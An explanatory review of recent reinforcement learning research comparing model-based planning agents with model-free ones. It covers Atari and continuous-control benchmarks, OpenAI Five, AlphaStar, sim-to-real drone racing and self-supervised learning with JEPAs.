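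DiscoRL has since overtaken MuZero without searching ahead. Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). They had a second network learn a learning rule, instead of writing one by hand like the Q-learning update. This network takes in a stretch of an agent's recent experience and outputs targets for the agent to move its policy and predictions towards. Many agents used the rule to learn different games. The researchers then calculated how changes to the rule would have affected the rewards those agents went on to earn, adjusted it to increase those rewards, and repeated the process.

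The discovered rule beat MuZero on the Atari benchmark and also worked well on games that weren't used to discover it. However, the Atari games were used to discover the rule, an advantage that MuZero's hand-written rule didn't have. Some of the agent's predictions also have no meaning fixed in advance, so the rule could determine what the agent learned to predict. DiscoRL is therefore strong evidence that an agent doesn't need search to reach the top of this benchmark, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need prediction.

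### Simulated bodies and robot arms

In continuous control, an agent sets quantities such as the force at each joint of a simulated animal. TD-MPC2 plans in these tasks by sampling short sequences of actions in a learned embedding space and using a value function to estimate the rewards that would follow them. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents a model-free alternative, MR.Q. It trains its network to predict embeddings and rewards, then learns values and a policy from the resulting representation, without planning or training on simulated rollouts.

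In *NASDAQ*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared these agents with DreamerV3 and with their own model-free method, also called NASDAQ, which predicts the next observation. The table gives mean scores. Gym scores are normalised against an older model-free agent, and each Control Suite task is scored out of 1,000.

| Benchmark | NASDAQ | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 5 movement tasks | 1.79 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
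| Control Suite, 28 tasks, body readings | 805 | 791 | 783 | 530 |
| Control Suite, 28 tasks, camera images | 606 | 598 | 492 | 463 |
| Atari 100k, relative to a human | 0.93 | 0.91 | – | 1.25 |

The model-free methods lead on all the movement tasks, though TD-MPC2 is close behind on the Control Suite when it receives the body's state directly. DreamerV3 still leads on Atari, with a network about 40 times larger than NASDAQ's. The developers of one of the competing methods reported these numbers. The ranking also depends on which model-based agent is included in the comparison. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that their agent outperformed DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, most of them from the same Control Suite.

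An experiment from August 2026 favours planning more clearly, because it added planning to an existing model-free learner and changed little else. In *Q-Learning With World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a Q-function only on transitions collected from simulated robot arms, and used a learned world model only to search ahead before each action. This method, QWM, learned faster than the same learner without search, with the largest gains on harder tasks such as assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it. It also beat several other model-free methods.

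In the same tests, TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2 succeeded only at the easiest task, lifting an object, within the allotted training. Both agents let the model's predictions influence what their value functions or policies learn, and Dong and colleagues blame the resulting build-up of errors. If they are right, a model can be good enough for planning two steps ahead but not for training a value function or policy. Another likely cause is that many such agents were designed for frequent rewards, whereas these tasks reward only success, although supplying more frequent rewards didn't solve the problem.

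### Diamonds from recorded video

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap tested whether an agent could learn a long task without practicing in the real environment, which none of these benchmarks covers. They trained the world model of their agent, Dreamer 4, on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside that model. In the real game, the agent obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions and a long chain of tools. DreamerV3 had already found diamonds, but it learned by practicing in the game.

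The agent succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. It outperformed its main competitors, but they learned by imitation, not by model-free reinforcement learning. Even so, learning only from recordings is the case where a world model has the clearest advantage in principle. A model-free agent can learn from recordings too, but it can't find out what would have followed an action that nobody in them took. A world model can at least predict it. Robots and vehicles often have to learn under the same restriction because their mistakes are expensive.

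### Why learned models fail

If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 50-step rollout is entirely correct with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The probability is 86% for DreamerV3's 15 steps and 98% for two steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that even 15 steps may be too many. In QWM, a search depth of two generally worked best, because one step showed too little of the consequences and deeper searches exposed the agent to more model errors.

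Real errors are rarely independent. A mistake can lead the rollout into a situation the training data didn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely, so the true figure may be well below 60%. But many errors don't affect the decision. An agent whose model misplaces a cloud can still steer a car correctly. An agent that replans after every action also starts each plan from a real observation.

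Some things are also hard to predict however good the model is. Ye and colleagues point out that in Pong it is easy to predict that a motionless player will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame in which the player will lose the point. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step.

The planner makes the model's errors worse because it picks the action that looks best, and an action may look best because the model overrates it. Suppose every action is worth 0 and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5 with 10 actions, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000, but the agent will still receive 0. A more thorough search therefore finds larger overestimates. This probably explains why QWM's performance fell when Dong and colleagues gave it too many candidate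 actions.

A policy trained inside a model can exploit the model's errors in the same way. During normal training, the agent keeps returning to the real game, where such tricks fail and the new experience corrects the model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes a stricter test, which freezes a successful agent's finished world model, trains a new policy inside it, and then tries that policy in the real game. An agent's high score doesn't show that its model would pass, because the model only had to be accurate enough to help that agent while new experience kept correcting it.

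### How model-free agents close the gap

Most modern Q-learning agents store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, which gives them some of the benefits of a model. In the earlier example, the reward at L dropped from 10 to 0, and the Q-learner made three useless trips before it turned right. If it had stored its old moves from S to L, it could have replayed one of those moves and the latest visit to L three times after the single run that started at L. The value of going left would have fallen below the 4 available at R, just as it did over the real trips, and the agent would have turned right without the three useless trips.

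Replay has limits that a model doesn't. The store also contains old visits to L with a reward of 10, and replaying those would push the value back up. It has no record of actions that the agent never took. But when the environment stays the same, as an Atari game does, old records remain accurate, and they contain no prediction errors that could accumulate. BBF makes eight updates for every action it takes, whereas DQN, the original deep Q-learning agent, made one update for every four actions. This also explains an early setback for model-based learning. Ye and colleagues recount that SimPLe, a model-based agent that had done well with little Atari data, had no clear advantage over Rainbow, an existing model-free agent, once other researchers had tuned Rainbow's settings for the same amount of data.

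Adding prediction as an extra training task closes much of the remaining gap. Rewards give an agent one number to learn from per step, while the next frame or its embedding gives hundreds. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by removing both of NASDAQ's prediction tasks. The mean score fell from 606 to 422 on the Control Suite with camera images, and from 0.93 to 0.38 on Atari 100k. The difference was smaller with direct readings of the body, which leave the network less to interpret. There, the agent scored 744 without either task, against 805 for the version that predicted the next observation.

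This makes the contest that Vendrov described less clear-cut. MR.Q, BBF and NASDAQ are model-free because they don't use their predictions to plan or to generate experience, but they do use self-supervised learning, which is half of what LeCun argued for. Like Fast-WAM in robotics, they are evidence for learning by prediction but not for planning.

### When planning is worth its cost

A planner pays for computing at every decision, whereas a trained policy pays mostly in advance. If planning costs c₁ per decision, the policy costs c₂, and training the policy to match the planner costs an extra T, the policy is cheaper overall after this many decisions:

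n = T / (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose that a planner runs its network 50 times per decision and a policy runs its network once, but training the policy takes 49 million more runs. The policy makes up for its extra training after a million decisions. An Atari agent that acts 15 times a second makes that many in under 19 hours, but a program that draws up one factory schedule a day would need more than 2,700 years.

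The formula assumes that a policy can match the planner, but with MuZero this was closer to true in Atari than in Go. In Atari, its policy did well with a single simulation, and more search brought small gains that stopped at about 100 simulations. In Go, the trained agent kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that search may help less in Atari because MuZero's model is less accurate there. Go also produces new positions in almost every game, so a policy can't have practised them all.

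Planning time matters as well as cost, but how much it matters depends on the task. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds per action, which would not be a drawback in choosing where to drill for oil. Dong and colleagues name the delay from searching as a limitation of QWM, and in their camera-based tests they could search only while collecting training data, not in the final evaluation. Training time also varies greatly with the kind of model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* puts training time on one graphics card at about four hours per game for DreamerV3 and about six days for DIAMOND, which generates its predictions as images.

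A trained policy therefore has the advantage when the task repeats, the response must be fast and practice is easy to obtain. These conditions also held for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, the agents that played Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Planning has the advantage when each decision is important enough to justify the wait, the model is reliable over the steps that matter, and the situation or goal is too new for any policy to have been trained on it. Most of the benchmarks here keep the rules and the goal fixed, so they barely test how well planners adapt to change. That may make model-free agents look better than they would in a home or a factory.

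It is now also possible to do the computation in advance without reinforcement learning. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of simulated environments, including StarCraft combat scenarios and navigation puzzles. The agent worked out from the code how actions led to rewards and wrote an ordinary program as the policy, in some tasks without running any trials. These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience, and they run without calling the language model again. The method works only where somebody has already written an accurate simulator, which is also where model-free learners have been able to gather experience most easily. A learned world model is most useful where no such code exists.

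## What did the Dota 2 and StarCraft II results show?

In 2019, two model-free agents reached the top levels of human play in Dota 2 and StarCraft II by training in the games themselves, which served as accurate simulators. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of StarCraft II players. These results showed that model-free learning can master long games in which much of the state is hidden, at least when practice is nearly unlimited. In drone racing, a model-free policy has since learned in an approximate simulator and then won races in the physical world.

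### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes and OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in that time. By comparison, a chess game usually takes about 80 moves.

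For each decision, the agent received about 16,000 values, such as the position and health of visible units, and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. It received these values instead of screen images because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation required. Most of the network's 159 million parameters were in an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next. This let the agent take account of enemies it could no longer see. Five copies of the network ran at once, one for each hero. The network produced a policy and a value estimate but didn't predict the next state.

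OpenAI trained the network by proximal policy optimization, or PPO. This method compares what followed each action with what the value function had expected. The difference is the advantage, A. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, but it limits the size of each change by maximising

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio within ε of 1. Suppose the policy attacked with a probability of 0.10, the attack went better than expected, and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't improve it more. The policy generates its own training data, so without this limit, too large an update after one lucky fight could worsen the data from later games.

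The agent trained through self-play, facing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. Because games are long and a win comes only at the end, the reward also depended on events such as hero deaths and the collection of resources. According to OpenAI, the agent gained about 45,000 years of experience over ten months. Training took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

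In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 games that counted as wins because people abandoned them, but the win rate without them is still about 99%.

The agent played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without several items that let a player control more than one unit. Hand-written scripts controlled which items its heroes bought and the order in which they learned their abilities. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the agent wasn't improving with the new ones fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

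### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft II

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that is mostly hidden from them. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Random exploration would almost never find a long sequence such as building aircraft and then using them well, so their agent, AlphaStar, first learned to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. After this imitation training alone, it ranked above 84% of human players.

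Model-free reinforcement learning provided the rest of the training, mainly by rewarding wins. A penalty discouraged the agent from making choices that differed too much from the imitator's. In some games, the agent also earned a bonus for following a strategy taken from a human game, which kept it practising a variety of strategies.

Ordinary self-play can go round in circles when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that plays only its latest version may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 agents. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's three races, and the other nine looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In half of their games, the main agents met past members of the league, with probabilities in proportion to

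(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01. The agent therefore meets the harder opponent 25 times as often.

Training lasted 44 days. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's AI chips and played 16,000 matches at once.

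DeepMind also restricted AlphaStar's speed and view. It could take at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute, while professionals make more than 300 a minute, according to Scientific American. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a program can jump between precise, unrelated actions in a way that people can't. AlphaStar had to move a camera to see parts of the map in full, and it had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing and acting. It played anonymously on the official online ladder, where it reached Grandmaster level with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked players.

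### Does model-free learning scale?

OpenAI had already concluded in 2018 that reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning at a "large but achievable scale". The final results support this if "planning" means acting now for the sake of a distant reward. Berner and colleagues estimated how far ahead their agent took rewards into account with the formula

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the time between decisions and γ is the discount factor. The agent's usual horizon was about three minutes. When they continued its training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often. A policy can therefore learn to make sacrifices that pay off minutes later without comparing possible futures as it plays.

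But both agents were tested in the same program they had practised in, so they never had to cope with a simulator's errors. During training, AlphaStar's value function also received information about the opponent's hidden units, which no player can see. In a smaller experiment, the agent's win rate fell from 82% to 22% without that information. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work in any contest between two teams with opposed interests that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Very few jobs meet those conditions, though many games do.

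OpenAI Five also practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years, about 40,000 times the 10,000 hours that a dedicated professional might play. PPO needs a constant supply of new games. In OpenAI's early-training tests, using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. BBF, the Atari agent, benefits from reusing its experience, so the difficulty with reuse is a weakness of OpenAI's method more than of model-free learning in general.

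OpenAI Five's training used more computing than the final design needed. Its developers changed the network and the game rules more than twenty times during training. A new agent trained from scratch on the final setup used about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the original. Even so, a physical robot could not practise anywhere near that much.

AlphaStar also depended heavily on human data. In shortened experiments on one map, an agent trained without it reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of only 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent. An agent trained with all the uses of human data reached 1,540. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence that trial and error can discover good strategies unaided. OpenAI Five is better evidence because it learned from no human games, though its rewards and scripts contained a good deal of human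 knowledge. AlphaStar's reliance on human data doesn't much strengthen the case for planning, however, because reinforcement learning took it from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2% without a world model.

How well the agents handled unfamiliar strategies is harder to assess. OpenAI let the public play against its agent partly to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat it, and 29 of 3,193 teams won a total of 42 games in four days. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's anonymous matches didn't test this, because opponents couldn't study the agent and play it again. Players who watched the published games noticed that AlphaStar scouted poorly and often failed to adapt its army to what it found. In one game, a version from the middle of training trapped its new units behind its own buildings. It destroyed a building to free them, then started rebuilding it before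 the units had left.

The league was meant to remove such weaknesses, and the main agents did improve against test agents that used human strategies they hadn't trained against. But the test covered only strategies that people already used.

### StarCraft II since 2019

Two later projects gave StarCraft II agents a learned model. Both found that looking ahead helped, but neither agent came close to AlphaStar.

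In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents only on recordings of about 1.4 million human StarCraft II games. One agent was a version of MuZero, the DeepMind agent that searches with a learned model. Searching before each action raised its Elo rating from 1,425 to 1,578, enough to win about 71% of games against the version without search. The best model-free agents were rated almost as high, at 1,563 and 1,548. AlphaStar, which had practised by playing the game and used vastly more computing, was rated much higher, at 2,968.

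Search helped only when the agent used it during play. When Mathieu and colleagues also trained the policy on the search results, as MuZero normally does, the policy collapsed to a few actions whose value the agent overestimated. Planners in other games also exploit their model's errors, and here the agent could not play new games to correct them.

The second project added a world model, StarWM, to a language model. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language model proposes an action, StarWM predicts what the player would see five seconds later, and the language model then keeps or revises that action. With the larger of two language models, this raised the win rate against three levels of built-in opponent from 20–25% to 40–50%.

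Some of the benefit could have come from letting the language model reconsider its decisions. To check, the researchers tested the smaller model against the hardest of the three opponents. It won none of its 20 games alone, one when it could reconsider without a prediction, and four with StarWM's predictions. This favours the world model, but the sample is very small. By comparison, Mathieu and colleagues' plain imitator won 88% of its games against a built-in opponent of the same level. StarWM forecast the player's own economy well, but its forecasts of enemy positions were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. The game also had to pause for about 12 seconds for each decision.

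Coding agents could already write programs for small StarCraft combat scenarios, and they can now write them for the full game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of the game, access to it and an empty file. The agents ran their own experiments and wrote programs that play without consulting a language model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. Each program played 16 test games, and they won 16, 5 and 12 of them respectively. Nobody has ranked these programs against people, so they can't be compared directly with AlphaStar.

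### Practising in simulation and racing in reality

In 2022, the commenter on Vendrov's post reasonably questioned whether model-free learning could succeed without the vast data that self-play provides. OpenAI had acknowledged that gathering so much experience outside a simulation can be impractical, though it pointed to a robot hand that had learned in simulation to turn a block. Since then, model-free policies have beaten human champions in a physical sport.

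*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports on Swift, a racing drone trained with PPO in a simulator. Swift practised for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured where the drone's movements and its estimates of its position differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator, and continued training. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. Its task was much narrower than Dota 2, since it flew one known track and took no account of its opponent.

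Roboticists have trained legged robots in a similar way. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk and to get up after a fall, using a simulator with a motor model based on measurements of real motors.

Another way to prepare a policy for reality is to vary the simulator during training, which researchers call domain randomization. Each practice run uses different physical properties, such as motor strength or air resistance, and training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all of them:

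maximise E_ξ [ R(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is the set of properties drawn for one run, R is the total reward, and E_ξ is the average over the draws. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 20 metres per second and is designed to slow down by 10 metres per second each second. It then needs 20 metres to stop. If the real drone brakes 30% less strongly, it needs about 29 metres, so a policy trained only with the intended braking strength would hit the wall. A policy also trained with weaker brakes would start braking earlier, but it would waste time on a drone that brakes as designed.

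Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, used this method for a drone that won a knockout tournament against three human world champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The most reliable policy, trained with almost every property varying by up to 50%, completed 88% of its 43 flights. The fastest policy was trained with smaller variations in many of those properties. On its fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed considerably from the standard simulation, though mostly by no more than 30%.

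The drone's best time in the knockout was 16.59 seconds, and the fastest human's was 19.14. But the official results list no finishing time for its three human opponents or for either drone in the final, so staying in the air seems to have mattered as much as speed.

Variation helps only if it covers the simulator's errors. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, a policy trained with domain randomization couldn't complete a lap once the simulation included realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, while Swift could. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it left out the drone's vision system's mistakes.

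### Is a simulator a world model?

A drone simulator, like a world model, calculates the next state from the current state and an action. Its predictions can differ from how the real drone flies, whereas in Dota 2 the simulator is the environment itself, so there is no such error. Swift's drone simulator was even partly learned, since its aerodynamic forces and later corrections were based on flight data.

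Swift counts as model-free because PPO learned only from simulated experience and the finished policy doesn't predict anything before it acts. But its training resembles Dreamer's, except that engineers wrote most of Swift's model. Drone racing is therefore good evidence that an agent can do without planning when it chooses an action, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn physical skills from little real-world experience without a model of the world.

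Practising in a simulator should not by itself make an agent count as model-based. Otherwise OpenAI Five would count too, and the term would cover nearly all successful reinforcement learning. It is more useful to ask whether people can supply the model. They can write down the physics of a drone, but nobody has written an accurate simulator of a busy kitchen.

A learned model can help even where engineers have written a simulator. SkyDreamer, from the same laboratory as MonoRace, controls a drone's motors directly from simplified camera images. Generating these images in a simulator is slow, so Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) used simulated flights only to train a world model and trained the policy inside it. The drone reached 21 metres per second, though it hasn't raced against champions. Its world model also estimates the drone's properties during flight, and the drone adjusted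 its path when the battery weakened. A policy without such estimates has to fly more cautiously to allow for every drone it might be controlling.

SkyDreamer still learned from a hand-written simulator, but Verraest and colleagues cite an earlier robot that used a related method to learn to walk from one hour of real-world practice, without a simulator. Walking is much simpler than Dota 2, so that hour can't be compared fairly with the 45,000 years of Dota 2 training. But the robot's result shows that a learned model can sometimes replace the simulator that model-free methods usually rely on.

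Other people are harder to simulate than physics. Zhang and colleagues, who built StarWM, point out that a player can't use even the StarCraft II engine as a world model during a match, because it needs the full state of the game and both players' actions. A player sees only part of the map and has to guess what the opponent will do. Self-play avoids this problem in training by using copies of the agent as opponents, and developers have also tried it for driving. It suits contests because a copy that is trying to win is a reasonable stand-in for a human opponent. It is much less useful for learning to teach or to care for patients, because a copy of the agent wouldn't behave like a pupil or a patient.

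## Does the success of self-supervised learning favour agents that plan with a world model?

Nobody can simulate a pupil or a patient well, but people have written a great deal about both, and a network can learn by predicting that text. Self-supervised learning of this kind gave today's language models most of their general knowledge, which is why Vendrov counted it in favour of LeCun's design. This success favours agents that start from a network trained by prediction, but it is much weaker evidence that those agents will plan, because the same network can also choose actions directly.

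### Predicting the next token

Language models learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of one. The network turns the text so far, the context c, into a list of numbers h(c). It also keeps a list w for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is higher the better its list matches h(c). Training lowers the loss for the token y that actually came next. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, write the loss as

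loss = −⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ exp⟨h(c), wᵥ⟩

The first term falls as the score of the correct token rises. The second grows with the scores of all the tokens, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't reduce the loss. Their sum is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token would have a probability of 67%. The loss would be 0.41 if that token came next and 2.41 if the third one did.

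To keep this loss low over billions of documents, a network has to infer what kind of text it is processing, and that lets it pick up new tasks from a few examples. Suppose one list in 100 gives English words with their French translations, and a pair such as "sea – mer" is 100 times as likely in such a list as in any other. After one such pair, the probability that the list contains translations rises from 1% to about 50%. After a second, it is 99%, so the best prediction after "house –" is "maison". A network that predicts well will therefore translate the word without any change to its weights or specific training in translation.

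Real networks only approximate this calculation, and it helps only if the training text contained something like the new task. Vendrov was right that a good predictive model can learn new tasks from little data, but it can do so without planning, because the calculation doesn't involve comparing the consequences of several actions.

### How much one example can teach

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, a set of lecture slides, compares how much information each kind of training provides.

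| Training method | What the network predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|
| "Pure" reinforcement learning | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |
| Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers supplied by people | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Self-supervised learning | Any hidden part of the input, such as future video frames | Millions of bits |

LeCun compares learning to a cake, with self-supervised learning as the sponge, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he also estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision alone.

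These figures measure how much the network has to predict, which can be very different from how much it learns. Most of the bits in a video frame describe detail that a JEPA is meant to leave out. A text token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so even a passage of 1,000 tokens falls far short of the millions of bits in the table. Yet text produced general-purpose models before video did, which suggests that bits per example are a poor guide to how much a network learns.

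The comparison also leaves out what the bits are about. A network could learn to predict every frame of a drone race without learning that crashing is bad, whereas a single reward can convey that. The slide is a good argument for adding prediction to an agent's training, but model-free agents such as BBF and NASDAQ already include it.

### Images and video

Self-supervised learning worked well for text years before it matched the best alternatives for images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network from Meta that has nearly closed the gap. It has 6.7 billion parameters and learned without captions or labels, mainly from 1.7 billion images that the researchers selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images. It learned to produce matching embeddings for different crops of the same picture and to predict the embeddings of hidden patches.

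The researchers then froze the network and tested its embeddings, usually by training a small classifier on them. The table compares the network with four others: its predecessor, DINOv2; SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learned from images paired with text; and V-JEPA 2, the video network used in the robot arm experiments. All figures are percentages except the tracking scores, which are out of 100.

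| Test | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming objects | 88.4 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 | – |
| ObjectNet, harder photographs | 79.0 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 | – |
| DAVIS, tracking objects in video | 83.3 | 76.6 | 62.9 | 49.8 | – |
| Kinetics, naming actions mostly from appearance | 88.2 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 88.8 | 84.3 |
| Something-Something, naming actions from motion | 70.8 | 68.4 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 75.4 |

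What a network learns by prediction depends heavily on what it has to predict. V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict hidden parts of videos, led by almost five points when the test depended on motion but came last when appearance was enough. DINOv3 came within a point of the best text-trained network on ImageNet and was far better at tracking objects, even though it had learned from still images.

As Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 for longer, it kept getting better at naming objects, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at outlining them. They fixed this by adding a loss term that kept the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. Training on captions still has some advantages. *Clipstral* (2026) reports that versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 that were later matched to text compete well at classifying images but trail SigLIP models at finding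 the right image for a caption.

Results in vision support LeCun's view that networks should predict embeddings. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) describes such training as far superior in vision to reconstructing the raw input, while language models still learn from raw tokens. But none of the tests in the table requires an agent to act, and a system can predict the future without using the prediction to plan. For example, *TAP-JEPA* (2026) uses V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the video network, to predict embeddings of what will happen next in a kitchen. A classifier then uses these embeddings to name the cook's next action, but the system doesn't choose any actions itself.

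### The missing premise

The argument that these successes favour LeCun's architecture has two premises: prediction is the best way to acquire general knowledge of the world, and a capable agent needs such knowledge. The conclusion is that developers will build agents around predictive models.

The first premise is well supported for text and at least close to true for images. The second is plausible for any agent that has to cope with unfamiliar situations. OpenAI Five learned to play one game without general knowledge, but it needed 45,000 years of practice. The conclusion is ambiguous, because "built around predictive models" could mean that the agent learned by predicting or that it consults predictions whenever it acts. The premises support only the first meaning. The second also requires the premise that an agent makes the best use of its knowledge by comparing predicted consequences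 when it makes a decision, and the success of pretraining doesn't establish that.

LeCun's slides list two uses for self-supervised learning. In one, a network learns general representations before supervised or reinforcement learning. In the other, it learns a forward model, which an agent can use to plan or to train a policy. All of these uses benefit from better self-supervised learning, but only planning requires the agent to run the forward model when it chooses an action.

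Engineers who want to control a robot arm with a frozen video encoder could add a small network that turns each embedding straight into a movement, and train it on recordings of skilled operators or by reinforcement learning. The robot would run both networks once per step, without predicting what happens next. Or the engineers could train a second network to predict the effect of each movement and use it to plan, as Assran and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2. Their planner needed 8,000 predictions to choose one movement. According to *LaLa-World* (2026), researchers had usually judged such encoders by recognition tasks, and V-JEPA 2 added planning as a test.

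The planner does have one advantage here, because it can learn from worse data. If an operator drops a cup, the recording is a bad example to copy, but a world model can still learn from it what happens when a gripper opens too early. This matters most in robotics, where recordings of skilled operators are scarce.

In text the situation is reversed. Programs, proofs and letters are records of what capable people chose to write, so a network that predicts them well already has a useful policy. Text is where self-supervised learning has succeeded most, and it is also where agents have had the least need for a separate planner. (Whether such a network contains a world model of its own is a separate question.)

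### Predicting a text and predicting the result of an action

When a language model writes a word, the only immediate effect is that the text becomes one word longer. The hard part is predicting which word a writer would choose, which is a policy learned by imitation. An agent in the physical world, however, needs to predict what would happen if it took a given action.

Some text records the consequences of actions. In the log of a programmer's session, for example, the computer's output follows each command, so a model that predicts the output is predicting the result of an action. But the people in such records had reasons for their actions, and those reasons can mislead the model.

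In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recorded moments of driving, 100 have an obstacle ahead. The drivers brake in 90 of those and crash in 9 of the 90. In the other 10 they don't brake, and they crash in 8. In the 900 moments when the road is clear, they brake 10 times and never crash. A crash therefore follows 9 of the 100 moments when they brake (9%) and 8 of the 900 when they don't (0.9%). A network that is given the drivers' actions but not the obstacles would correctly predict that a crash is more likely after braking, and a planner that relied on this prediction to avoid crashes would never brake.

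The forecast is accurate for those drivers but useless for choosing an action. If the recordings also showed the obstacles, the network would learn that braking cuts the risk from 80% to 10% when something is in the way. An agent could also learn the effect of braking by experiment. If it braked at random, it would crash about 1% of the time when it braked and 8% when it didn't. More recordings without the obstacles wouldn't help, since even a billion would contain the same error. Besides the recorded actions that Zhu says it needs, a world model needs data on what the people who acted could see, or some experience of its own.

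### The October 2026 study

On 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun posted the study that contains the formula for the next-token loss. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reported the study as claiming that a small, well-fed AI model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Balestriero and LeCun measured something narrower, namely how closely a text model's embeddings agree with those of an image model.

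They embedded 1,024 images with DINOv2 and the images' captions with a text model. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to DINOv2 and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the text model. They then counted how many of the ten images had their captions among the ten captions. Chance would give about 0.1 matches.

| Text model | Parameters | Average matches out of 10 |
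|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on different descriptions of one image | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| CLIP's text encoder, trained with images | – | 1.24 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA trained on two altered copies of one text | 109 million | 0.88 |

The best model learned to give similar embeddings to different descriptions of the same image. Balestriero and LeCun call such descriptions "good views" because they share the scene but not the wording. They argue that next-token prediction resembles a JEPA with bad views, because the beginning and the continuation of a document also share an author and a style. With good views, the JEPA matched the next-token model's score after 21.6 million training samples instead of 900 million.

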